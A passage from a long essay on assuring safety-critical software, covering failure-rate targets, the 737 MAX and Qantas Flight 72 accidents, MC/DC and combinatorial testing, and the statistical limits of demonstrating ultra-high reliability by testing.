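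An engineer could know every action the software can take and still misjudge which are hazardous, so the strong conclusion does not imply the weaker one. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car stopped, then dragged the victim along the road while trying to pull over. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision. A complete list of the car's manoeuvres would have included it, but someone also had to realise that it can be deadly when a person is under the car.

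Safety can also be easier to establish than detailed behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "viability domains", regions of operation where a system remains safe. Engineers can tell whether a reactor core is in such a region from a few measurements of pressure, temperature, flow and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of what is happening inside it. They can therefore reason about a system's safety with limited understanding of its components. This suggests that the tenet of near-complete understanding makes most sense when applied to the whole system and its hazards. Applied that way, it permits designs in which a simple, well-understood device limits a component that nobody can analyse.

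### How low the failure rate has to be

An obvious objection to the first premise is that people accept much greater risks every day. Bloomfield and Rushby put US road deaths at about 35,000 a year and the fatal accident rate at a little over ten per billion miles. At an average of 25 miles per hour, that is

> 10 per 10⁹ miles × 25 miles per hour = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

or 250 times the aviation target. Self-driving cars that were ten times safer than people would have a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby print 4 × 10⁻⁷ for this case, probably a slip, since a billion miles at that speed takes 4 × 10⁷ hours.

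They report wide agreement that self-driving cars should be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would bring the target close to the aviation figure or below it. Germany had about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and as evidence of the public mood they quote Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, who thought even 320 caused by driverless cars would be a disaster.

Diess may well be right about the public, but this is a poor way to set a safety target. If cars ten times safer than human drivers did all the driving in the United States, road deaths would fall from 35,000 a year to 3,500. Keeping those cars off the road until they were a hundred times safer would mean 31,500 more deaths a year.

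The first premise therefore holds only where people already face a very low risk that a new system could raise. Airline passengers and people who live near a nuclear plant are in that position. A flight-control computer that caused one fatal crash in ten million hours would beat the hourly rate for American drivers, but it would still miss the aviation target by a factor of a hundred.

### From one input to the next

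A bridge that carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will carry 15. Hardware engineers rely on this kind of interpolation all the time, but Jonathan Bowen warns in *The Ethics of Safety-Critical Systems* that it does not apply to software. Changing a single bit of a program can have no effect or a very unpredictable one.

Suppose a simplified trip program should shut down a reactor when its core exceeds 200 degrees, but the program stores the temperature as a number from 0 to 255. It passes tests at 210 and 250 degrees. Those tests don't reveal that at 256 degrees the stored number returns to 0 and the program treats the core as cold.

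The contrast with bridges is only partial, since a steel column can buckle suddenly and plenty of software behaves smoothly over wide ranges of input. But engineers have a theory that lets them predict roughly when buckling will happen, which makes it safe to interpolate between 10 and 20 tonnes. With software, the equivalent knowledge has to come from the design. Someone who reads the toy program can see that it treats every temperature from 201 to 255 alike, and that trouble starts at 256. It is then reasonable to interpolate between test results, but doing so also relies on understanding the program.

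The third premise also has exceptions, because testers can try every input to a very small component. The reactor rule has eight possible inputs. A program that reads two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion, which a computer running a million tests a second could test in a little over an hour. If the program also uses the previous pair of readings, to see how fast the coolant is heating, the same computer would need about 585,000 years. Even for the smaller program, someone has to know from the design that nothing else, such as timing or stored data, affects the result.

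Engineers can test only a sample of what a larger program can do. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini see subtle design faults as the main obstacle to very high dependability. A sample can easily miss such faults, and engineers cannot run the software long enough to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

### Reasons can be wrong too

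Engineers make mistakes in reasoning as well as in programming. Bowen reports that when people check handwritten proofs by machine, they find that most of the theorems are correct but most of the proofs are wrong. Bowen advises never treating proof as an alternative to testing.

This creates a difficulty for the fourth premise. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of engineers who are 95% confident that their assurance work has succeeded, which leaves a 5% chance that the software contains a dangerous fault. A faulty program may run for years before anything triggers the fault, so 5% is not a failure rate. But to get from there to an expected rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the engineers would also have to know that any remaining fault takes effect no more than once in 50 million hours:

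> 0.05 × (1 / 50,000,000 hours) = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Reasoning about the design is unlikely to tell them that. Bloomfield and Rushby propose combining this reasoning with testing and early experience in service, because hours without a failure are stronger evidence when engineers already have good reason to think the software has no faults.

Parnas reached a similar position. Slides from the University of Limerick (2005), where Parnas then worked, compare assurance to a tripod, which falls over if any leg is missing. The three legs are precise mathematical documentation with systematic review, extensive testing, and qualified people following approved processes. The testing includes random tests, partly to catch oversights that the developers and reviewers share.

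The fourth premise should therefore be that confidence must rest partly on reasons. If the claim is as demanding as aviation's, that still rules out a system whose testers can offer only a good test record.

### Correct software and the Boeing 737 MAX

Software can do exactly what its specification says and still cause a crash. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward than on earlier models, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

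The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The sensor in use gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all, and regulators around the world grounded the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the accidents an egregious example of a typical problem. The mistake was in the requirements, because Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby also say that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have traced all the software-related accidents to improperly validated requirements. Manufacturers achieved this verification record mainly with code reviews, automated checks of the program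 text and testing, and with very little formal proof.

The clean record is at least as likely to be a result of engineers' efforts to find out what their software does as evidence that those efforts are excessive. The record also predates the A320 incident of October 2025, in which the newer software was more vulnerable to corrupted data than the version it replaced. That incident is hard to classify because people could reasonably blame either the requirements or the checking.

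Nancy Leveson has argued that a reliable system can still be unsafe, because accidents can arise from the way parts interact even when every part works as intended. MCAS is a good example. In the notation above, Boeing's engineers could have known B(s) perfectly, since a steep reading led to a nose-down command, but they misjudged H(s). Their safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and counter it within a few seconds, but the crews faced several alarms at once and a command that kept coming back.

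Analyzing everything the software could do would have helped only if the analysis had included false readings and realistic assumptions about the crew. Aviation regulators already treat software as part of a larger system. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software in its role on a particular aircraft.

The objection shows that understanding the program is not sufficient for safety, but such understanding may still be necessary, and Boeing's repair of MCAS depended on it. Once the engineers had recognised the hazard, they limited what the software could do. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes so hard that the pilots cannot overcome it with the control column.

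### Pilots and drivers

Authorities license pilots and drivers without understanding how their brains work. A driving examiner watches a candidate for less than an hour, and nobody asks for proof that the candidate will never turn into oncoming traffic. If observation is enough to license people, it seems unfair to demand more of software.

A driving test can be short because examiners already know a lot about people. They can assume that the candidate will recognise a child in an unusual costume and does not want to die. An artificial system that passes the same test may lack abilities that nobody thought to check, because every human candidate has them. Long experience with similar systems could teach examiners more about what to expect, although each new version may behave differently from the last.

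People also fail separately. One exhausted driver endangers the people nearby, while a systematic fault is present in every car that runs the program.

The comparison is weakest for systems with the strictest safety targets, because nobody claims that a pilot makes a fatal mistake only once in a billion hours. Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit and give them checklists, warnings and support from air traffic controllers. Railways use interlocks so that a tired signaller cannot send two trains onto the same track. The designers of MCAS, the flight control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, expected too much of pilots when the system malfunctioned, which contributed to two fatal crashes.

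Observation can establish a fairly low failure rate for an operator whose inner workings we can't inspect, as it has for human drivers. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so statisticians know the fatal accident rate very well. But that rate comes from accidents that have already happened, and a regulator has to decide about a new system before it has a record like that.

Aircraft already rely on human pilots, whom nobody fully understands. This is a good argument against banning every component that nobody fully understands, but it does not justify relying on such a component alone when a single mistake could kill hundreds of people.

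### An AI system that outperforms doctors

Sometimes people do a task poorly and an opaque system does it much better. On 22 October 2026 *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. It runs on large language models, whose inner workings nobody can explain in detail.

Medical AI systems typically receive all of a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft's researchers wanted something closer to a real consultation, so in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* they converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary and has to ask for everything else. A separate "gatekeeper" model reveals a finding only when specifically asked for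 it. The researchers score the final diagnosis and add up the cost of the visits and tests.

MAI-DxO assigns different jobs to several AI agents, which propose diagnoses, choose tests, challenge assumptions and track costs. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* that the system diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians using reference materials and about 22% for those without them. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. Microsoft says the system also reached the right diagnosis at half or even a third of the cost.

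An earlier version of the study compared the system only with physicians working without references. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticised these conditions as artificial, since doctors can normally consult textbooks and colleagues. The published version partly addresses this criticism by giving physicians references. This raised their score by about 14 percentage points, but the gap between them and the system remained large.

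The results are also limited because the patients were simulated and the costs were estimates. The researchers expect a smaller gap against specialists, who would see many of these patients in practice. Microsoft plans to begin testing the system at a Boston hospital. A different *Science* study found that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on diagnostic tasks that included real emergency cases. Epocrates' summary *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) recommends using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients as they arrive.

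The difference is still large enough to be convincing. With about 300 cases, chance could plausibly move a score of 83% by about four points in either direction, far too little to explain a 47-point lead. A patient with a baffling illness who can see only a generalist would have good reason to want the system's opinion. Refusing to use the system because nobody can explain how its model works would leave more patients with the wrong diagnosis.

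An average score gives little information about the kinds of mistakes a system makes, because a wrong diagnosis that leads to an unnecessary blood test counts the same as one that leads to a fatal delay. It is also hard to set limits on a diagnosis in advance. A pump's designer can work out a maximum dose, but which diagnoses would be hazardous depends on what is wrong with the patient, and the system has to find that out.

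The study is therefore a strong argument against demanding near-complete understanding of every AI system that affects people's health. The first premise fails in the hard cases it examined, because physicians got nearly two thirds of them wrong and no available option had a tiny failure rate. The premise still holds for a reactor, where a trip system that was right 83% of the time would leave the core unprotected in about one emergency out of six.

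## Tests derived from requirements and code structure

Engineers can run only a tiny share of the possible tests on most critical programs, so they need good grounds for choosing which ones to run. In civil aviation, they write tests for each requirement, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. If some code never ran, either the tests are incomplete or the program contains code that isn't based on any requirement.

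### Normal and abnormal inputs

Airborne software has two layers of requirements. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, while low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the testing rules of DO-178B, which remain in its successor, DO-178C. Teams must test the high-level requirements at levels A to D and the low-level ones at levels A to C. For the reactor trip, a high-level requirement could be that pressing the button always shuts the reactor down. A low-level one could be that the program treats the core as hot above 200 degrees.

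Tests with normal inputs check that the program does what each requirement describes. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend at least three such tests for every comparison with a limit. For the trip, that means readings of 199, 200 and 201 degrees. Their example is a requirement to check whether a number is 5,000 or less. A program that used 500 by mistake would pass tests at −30,000 and 30,000. Tests at 5,000 and 5,001 would catch that mistake, but a program that checked whether the number was exactly 5,000 would pass both.

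Robustness tests use abnormal inputs, such as a temperature no reactor could reach or a signal that stops arriving. They would probably catch the toy program that treats a core at 256 degrees as cold, even though no requirement mentions 256, because testers routinely try readings far above the expected range.

Testing every requirement still leaves gaps, because programmers have to settle many details that the requirements leave open. Hayhurst and colleagues show that different code can meet the same requirement, using an example similar to this one. A program must report when a traffic light is red. One programmer checks that the red lamp is lit, and another checks that neither the green nor the yellow lamp is lit. The two versions agree as long as exactly one lamp is lit, but the second also reports red during a power cut. Someone who writes tests from the requirement alone does not know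 which version the programmer chose.

### Statements, decisions and conditions

*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code's structure a set of tests has exercised. Its definitions use two terms. A *condition* is a true-or-false expression without any AND, OR or NOT, such as "temperature above 200". A *decision* is the whole expression the program evaluates, such as the trip rule.

The table applies the main measures to the program "if manual OR (hot AND low flow), send the trip signal". The three digits in each test are the values of manual, hot and low flow, in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

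| Measure | What the tests must do | DO-178C levels that require it | Tests that suffice for the trip | A faulty program that passes them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | A, B, C | 101 | Always trips |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A, B | 101, 001 | Ignores both sensors |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition independently affects its decision | A | 101, 001, 011, 010 | Uses "exclusive or" |
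| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | None | All eight | None |

MC/DC also requires tests to give every condition both values and to use every entry and exit point in the program, as Kvalsvik (2025) explains in *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection*. Standards for cars, railways and industrial equipment call for MC/DC at their highest levels too, according to *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025). Neural networks have few decisions in their code, so researchers have devised other coverage measures for them.

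Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. When a team finds code that no test has run, it should first ask why the code is there. The logging routine left over in the trip computer would show up here, because no test of a requirement would run it. If the code is legitimate, the team adds the missing requirement or test.

Writing tests by reading the code that existing tests have not run would be quicker than deriving them from the requirements, but such tests are much weaker evidence. They cannot reveal a feature that the programmer forgot, because there is no code for it. People who read the code first also tend to accept whatever the program does as correct.

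### Four tests of the reactor trip

To show that a condition independently affects a decision, a tester needs two tests that differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. The four tests in the table include such a pair for each signal:

- Manual: 101 trips and 001 does not.
- Hot: 011 trips and 001 does not.
- Low flow: 011 trips and 010 does not.

Suppose the programmer writes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true, in place of the outer OR. Confusing the two is easy in C, where the operators can differ by a single character. The faulty program gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on it. But on 111, the core is overheating, the coolant is failing and an operator presses the button. Both sides are then true, so the program does not shut the reactor down, even though it would have done so if the operator had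 not pressed the button.

The tests also miss a misplaced bracket. The rule "(manual OR hot) AND low flow" gives the right answers on 101, 001, 011 and 010, again with full coverage, but the button does nothing unless the flow is already low. Replacing 101 with 110 would keep full coverage of the correct program and catch the mistake. Two teams could therefore both report 100% coverage, though only one would find the fault.

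The eight combinations of inputs allow 2⁸ = 256 rules. Four tests fix the answers for four combinations and leave the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 rules pass. One of these is correct and 15 are wrong, so the tests exclude 240 of the 255 wrong rules, or 94%.

Any four different tests would exclude as many wrong rules, but the tests chosen for MC/DC catch common mistakes, such as ignoring a sensor or swapping AND and OR. Running all eight tests would exclude every wrong rule, and there is no good reason to run fewer for a program this small. A careful reading of the requirement would also have led to tests that catch both faults. The button must fire the trip regardless of the other signals, so a tester should press it under all four combinations of the sensors.

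### The cost of MC/DC

Aircraft makers have complained about MC/DC for decades. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, describes an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

Most logical expressions in aircraft software seem easy to test for MC/DC. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of the logical expressions in five level A systems from two aircraft models in 1995. Of about 20,000 expressions, 81% had a single condition, for which MC/DC requires no more than decision coverage does. A small number of long expressions are harder to test, and two of them had at least 36 conditions. Testing every combination of 36 inputs at 100 tests a second would take about 22 years.

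The number of tests that MC/DC needs grows much more slowly. The original version, "unique-cause" MC/DC, requires pairs of tests that differ in only one condition, and it needs at least N + 1 tests for N conditions. A later version, "masking" MC/DC, lets other conditions change if they cannot affect the outcome. For example, when someone presses the trip button, the sensor readings make no difference. Kvalsvik gives the minimum for this version as 2√N, rounded up, which is 12 tests instead of 37 for 36 conditions. Kvalsvik also cites research by Boeing's John Chilenski in which the two versions were about equally good at finding faults.

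Engineers used to measure MC/DC largely by hand. Several compilers, including the widely used Clang and GCC, gained built-in MC/DC measurement between 2019 and 2024. This has weakened the complaint about cost, though engineers still have to find the missing tests and account for unexplained code.

A team can also reduce the number of tests it needs by rewriting the code. If the trip program first calculates "danger = hot AND low flow" and then "trip = manual OR danger", three tests (011, 101 and 010) achieve MC/DC on each line. The team could then drop 001, the only one of the original four tests in which the trip signal stays off because the core is cool. The program behaves exactly as before, but the team can reach 100% MC/DC coverage with weaker tests, an effect Hayhurst and colleagues warn about.

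### From eight combinations to 2⁶⁵

A real trip program receives numbers from its sensors. If the temperature and the flow are each 32-bit numbers and the button adds one bit, the program has 2⁶⁵ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take over a million years. MC/DC still requires only four tests, because the program has three conditions.

*Combinatorial testing* relies on the idea that most failures depend on only a few inputs at once. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives an example of a failure that occurs only if the altitude adjustment is set to 0 metres and the flow is below 2.2 litres per minute. Testing every pair of values together at least once is enough to find this fault, without testing every combination of all the settings.

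Testing every combination of a few settings at a time can take far fewer tests than testing every combination of all the settings. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a word processor with ten text styles, such as bold and italic, that can each be on or off. Testing every combination of the ten would take 1,024 tests, but 13 tests can cover every possible setting of any three styles because each test covers many triples at once.

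In 1999, NIST began studying how many factors real failures involve. In a NASA database application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. The figures for medical devices, a web browser and a server rose similarly, reaching 100% at four to six factors. NIST has since looked at thousands of failure reports, and *Our Research Program* states that it found none that needed more than six. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason, but acknowledges that they do not guarantee finding every defect.

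The two faulty trip programs fit this pattern. The misplaced bracket causes a failure whenever someone presses the button while the flow is normal. This failure depends on two factors, so any set of tests that covers all pairs will catch it. The exclusive or causes a failure only when all three signals are true, so a set that covers all pairs can miss it. The sets {000, 011, 101, 110} and {111, 100, 010, 001} both cover all pairs, but only the second catches the fault.

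NIST's data give good reason to use combinatorial tests, but weaker reason to treat six factors as a limit. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, NIST called the first six studies "certainly not conclusive", and in one of them the researchers had planted the errors. Failure reports also cover only failures that have already happened. A fault triggered only by eight unusual values at once would rarely appear in the data, but a large fleet could still encounter it eventually.

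Testers also have to reduce each 32-bit reading to a handful of values. NIST advises keeping to fewer than about ten, because the number of tests grows in proportion to

> vᵗ × log n

for n inputs with v values each, when the tests must cover every combination of t inputs. With three-way combinations, doubling the number of values means about eight times as many tests. Adding more inputs costs much less, and NIST has produced test sets for programs with more than 2,000 of them.

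Testers need to know the program to choose the values, as with the toy trip that fails at 256 degrees. NIST recommends measuring structural coverage afterwards to check the choice. Suppose a line of code runs only when A and B are both true, one of their four combinations. Tests that cover more than three quarters of the combinations must run that line. If tests that cover all of them still leave some code unexecuted, the tester has probably overlooked a value at which the program changes its behaviour. Measuring coverage would not expose the toy program's failure, because no line of code runs only when it fails.

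Every test also needs a correct answer to compare with the program's output. NIST calls this the most glaring of the problems, because a tool can generate a thousand inputs in moments but someone has to establish the correct result for each. Looking only for crashes is the easiest solution, but it would be nearly useless for a trip system, whose most dangerous failure is to keep running with no sign of a fault. Random tests drawn from real use need correct answers too, though their purpose is to estimate how often the software will fail.

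### Does higher coverage mean fewer missed faults?

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes compared coverage with the number of faults that tests catch. They assembled 31,000 test sets for five large Java programs by choosing at random from the developers' own tests, then planted small artificial faults in the programs and counted how many each set caught. Larger sets reached higher coverage and caught more faults. But among sets with the same number of tests, coverage had only a low to moderate correlation with fault detection, and stricter measures of coverage predicted it no better than statement coverage.

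This is good evidence against judging ordinary software by its coverage percentage. It is less informative about aircraft software, because the programs studied were not safety-critical and the test sets did not aim for full coverage. At level A, a team has to explain every gap in coverage, and the explanations can reveal missing requirements that a percentage would not.

*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay et al., 2015) compares random tests with tests that a tool generated to achieve coverage, using seven systems, several of them from avionics. An equal number of random tests often caught as many faults as the generated tests, and sometimes more. Gay and colleagues also took random tests and discarded those that added no coverage. The remaining tests caught up to 13.5% more faults than the generated ones. A tool with a coverage target tends to find the easiest input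 that reaches each piece of code, and the effect of a fault may never reach the output. These results support the aviation rule that tests should come from a source other than the code, with coverage used to check them.

The best evidence for MC/DC comes from tests of the software that controlled the orientation of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. Arnaud Dupuy and Nancy Leveson (2000) ran ordinary functional tests first and then the extra tests needed for MC/DC. The extra tests found important errors that the functional tests could not have detected. MC/DC took about 40% of the total testing time. This was only one program, and better functional tests might have left less for MC/DC to find, but the study shows that MC/DC can be worth the time it takes.

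### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost only 690 feet, but the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the twelve crew. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

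The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the cause to a gap in the logic of the flight-control computers. Three units measured the angle at which the wings met the air. The computers normally used the average of the first two and compared all three for consistency. If one of the first two differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and kept using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted the next readings as valid.

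On Flight 72 the first unit began to send brief false readings, or spikes. The computers filtered out almost all of them. But if one spike started the 1.2-second wait and another was present when the wait ended, the computers accepted the second. Just before the first drop, a false reading of 50.6 degrees brought the average to 26 degrees. The computers pushed the nose down, as their designers had intended for an aircraft at such a steep angle.

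Airbus had introduced the flaw while correcting another. The first version of the logic came from the smaller A320. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight-control design, two units on one side of the aircraft were briefly wrong and the system rejected the correct one on the other side. Engineers redesigned the logic and added the 1.2-second wait. They tested the situation that had prompted the change and repeated earlier tests to check that nothing else had broken.

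Nobody tested two spikes 1.2 seconds apart because nobody had thought of that case. The requirements covered a reading that ran away to a wrong value, but not one that kept jumping back and forth. Airbus knew about occasional spikes but had never seen a unit send a long series of them, and the supplier's failure analysis of the unit did not include such a series either. Airbus's safety assessment considered a false nose-down command, but the only cause it identified was two units giving wrong readings at the same time.

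Airbus had developed the software to the strictest level of DO-178A, the standard then in force, and developed later revisions to level A. Structural coverage would have been unlikely to expose the flaw. A test with a single spike already runs the full wait, so adding a second spike as the wait ends probably runs no new code. Combinatorial tests would have found the flaw only if testers had treated the time between spikes as an input and included 1.2 seconds among its values.

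Under DO-178B, published in December 1992, developers should work out how incoming data could fail when they plan robustness tests. The ATSB notes that the standard gives no further guidance on which kinds of failure to consider. Even if the specification had required the logic to withstand any failure of a single unit, the engineers might not have done more testing, because they already believed that it did.

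The ATSB thinks Airbus could probably have found the flaw by working systematically through every type of input in each mode of the logic, especially at the changes between modes. That would be a huge task for a whole flight-control system, but it was more reasonable for a small change to one calculation.

A330s and A340s had flown more than 28 million hours, and this was the only known case in which the flaw had pushed an aircraft's nose down. That is a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, within the 10⁻⁷ allowed for failures of this severity. The ATSB still called the flaw "very undesirable", and Airbus redesigned the logic.

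## What a long run without failures can show

The fault in the A330's flight-control logic was present on every flight, but nobody could predict when the false readings that triggered it would occur. Like Thomas, Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that such uncertainty about inputs gives even a deterministic program a probability of failure.

A program's *operational profile* is the frequency with which each input occurs in real use. A deterministic program's probability of failure is the sum of the frequencies of the inputs on which it fails. For example, the faulty reactor trip program that uses "exclusive or" fails to trip the reactor when all three signals are true. If all three are true in one emergency out of 200, the program fails on 0.5% of demands. At a plant where operators press the button at the first alarm, all three might be true in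 half of the emergencies, and the same program would fail on 50% of demands.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of demands, and a tester draws n demands at random from the operational profile. The chance that the program passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants enough tests that a program this bad would have only a 5% chance of getting through:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

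The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

To support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, a tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 46,000 for 99%. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need about 342 years.

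The 95% means that a program that missed the target would fail at least once in 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this program meets the target. Calculating that probability requires a judgment about the program made before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that people base decisions on both kinds of "confidence" although they have radically different meanings.

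The rule holds only if the tests follow the operational profile and are independent of one another, the tester notices every wrong answer, and the program stays the same throughout. One failure raises the required number of tests from 3/p to about 4.7/p. If the programmers then fix the fault, the count restarts from zero because the program has changed.

These numbers are manageable when each test takes a fraction of a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test set-up for a control algorithm in military use. It ran 320 tests a second on each processor core and spent most of that time working out the right answers. At that speed, a 32-core machine would finish 4.6 million tests in under eight minutes, enough to claim one failure in a million demands with 99% confidence. For a program that runs continuously, claiming one failure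 in a million hours with the same confidence requires 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible.

Even a modest reliability figure for software can improve a design. In an example of Ashmore's, a system fails if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails on its own. The backup fails once in 100 times and the third part once in 100,000. Engineers who assume that the software practically never fails will spend their money on improving the third part. But if the best failure rate anyone can justify for the software is also one in 100, and the two fail independently, the software and its backup fail together once in 10,000 times, ten times as often as the third part.

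### Butler and Finelli's calculation

Two NASA engineers worked out what all this implied for aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, model a program that receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with the same small probability p. Its chance of failing within t hours is

> 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

They set a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than the usual aviation figure. To meet it, a flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second could fail on no more than about 2.8 inputs in 10¹⁵, and would have to average at least ten billion hours between failures. The table gives the average wait for a single failure if the program only just meets the target.

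| Copies on test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli note that more than ten copies of such a system are rarely affordable. Testing under the zero-failure rule would take three times as long as the table shows.

The wait is much shorter for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait for a single copy falls to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. Butler and Finelli exclude slow systems from their argument because such systems are not usually real-time, and add that slower systems tend to need more time per input. But the exception matters for equipment that only has to act in rare emergencies.

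Programmers normally fix faults as they find them, and they can try to use the resulting improvement as evidence. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the falling failure rate and extends it to the latest version. Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an earlier experiment. One failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divides the failure probability by about four, so 23 repairs would be enough to meet the target. But finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second, because it would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

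Littlewood found the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. The system's average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 seconds, less than a fourfold improvement, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing them improves reliability less. In a large set of problem reports from IBM, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear only once in about 5,000 years of running.

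A repair can also make a program worse, as happened with the A330's logic, and there is no limit to how much worse. Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, even when the target is modest. A cautious assessor counts only the failure-free running since the last change.

Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail on the same input about three times in 10¹² inputs. A system that receives one input a second would then fail about once in 10⁸ hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the failures are not independent, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

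John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in the 1980s with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together much more often than the assumption predicts. Programmers make similar mistakes, and Littlewood describes a less obvious cause, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose each version fails on one input in 1,000, but all of its failures fall among the hardest 1% of inputs, where it fails one time in ten. Two versions then fail together on

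> 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 input in 10,000

which is a hundred times as often as independence predicts. Voting still brings some improvement, but nobody can say how much without measuring how often versions fail together, and for aviation targets that takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli imagine a team whose versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, with two failing together once in ten million. After a century of testing, the team would probably have seen no joint failure. If it then assumed independence, it would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300.

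### The same again, at even odds

According to Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, a system that has run for some time without failing has, in the absence of other information, only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

One way to derive this is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. A run of t₀ hours without failure makes high rates less plausible, in proportion to the chance that each would have produced such a run. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives the chance of a further t hours without failure:

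> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of running for another t hours without one is one half when t equals t₀. Someone who wants to be 95% sure that the next 1,000 hours will be free of failures must first observe 19,000 failure-free hours.

Littlewood stresses that this limits what people can know about a system's reliability before it enters service, not how reliable they can make it. Some aircraft systems have proved extremely reliable over decades, although their makers did not have the test results to show it when the first passengers boarded.

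Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept lower targets or give up measuring reliability by experiment, and find neither option appealing.

### Starting with some confidence

The main reply to Butler and Finelli is that assessors also know how the software works and how people checked it. Bloomfield and Rushby use *conservative Bayesian inference* to combine this knowledge with test results. Salako and Muhammad derive worst-case predictions of this kind for software that responds to separate demands in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

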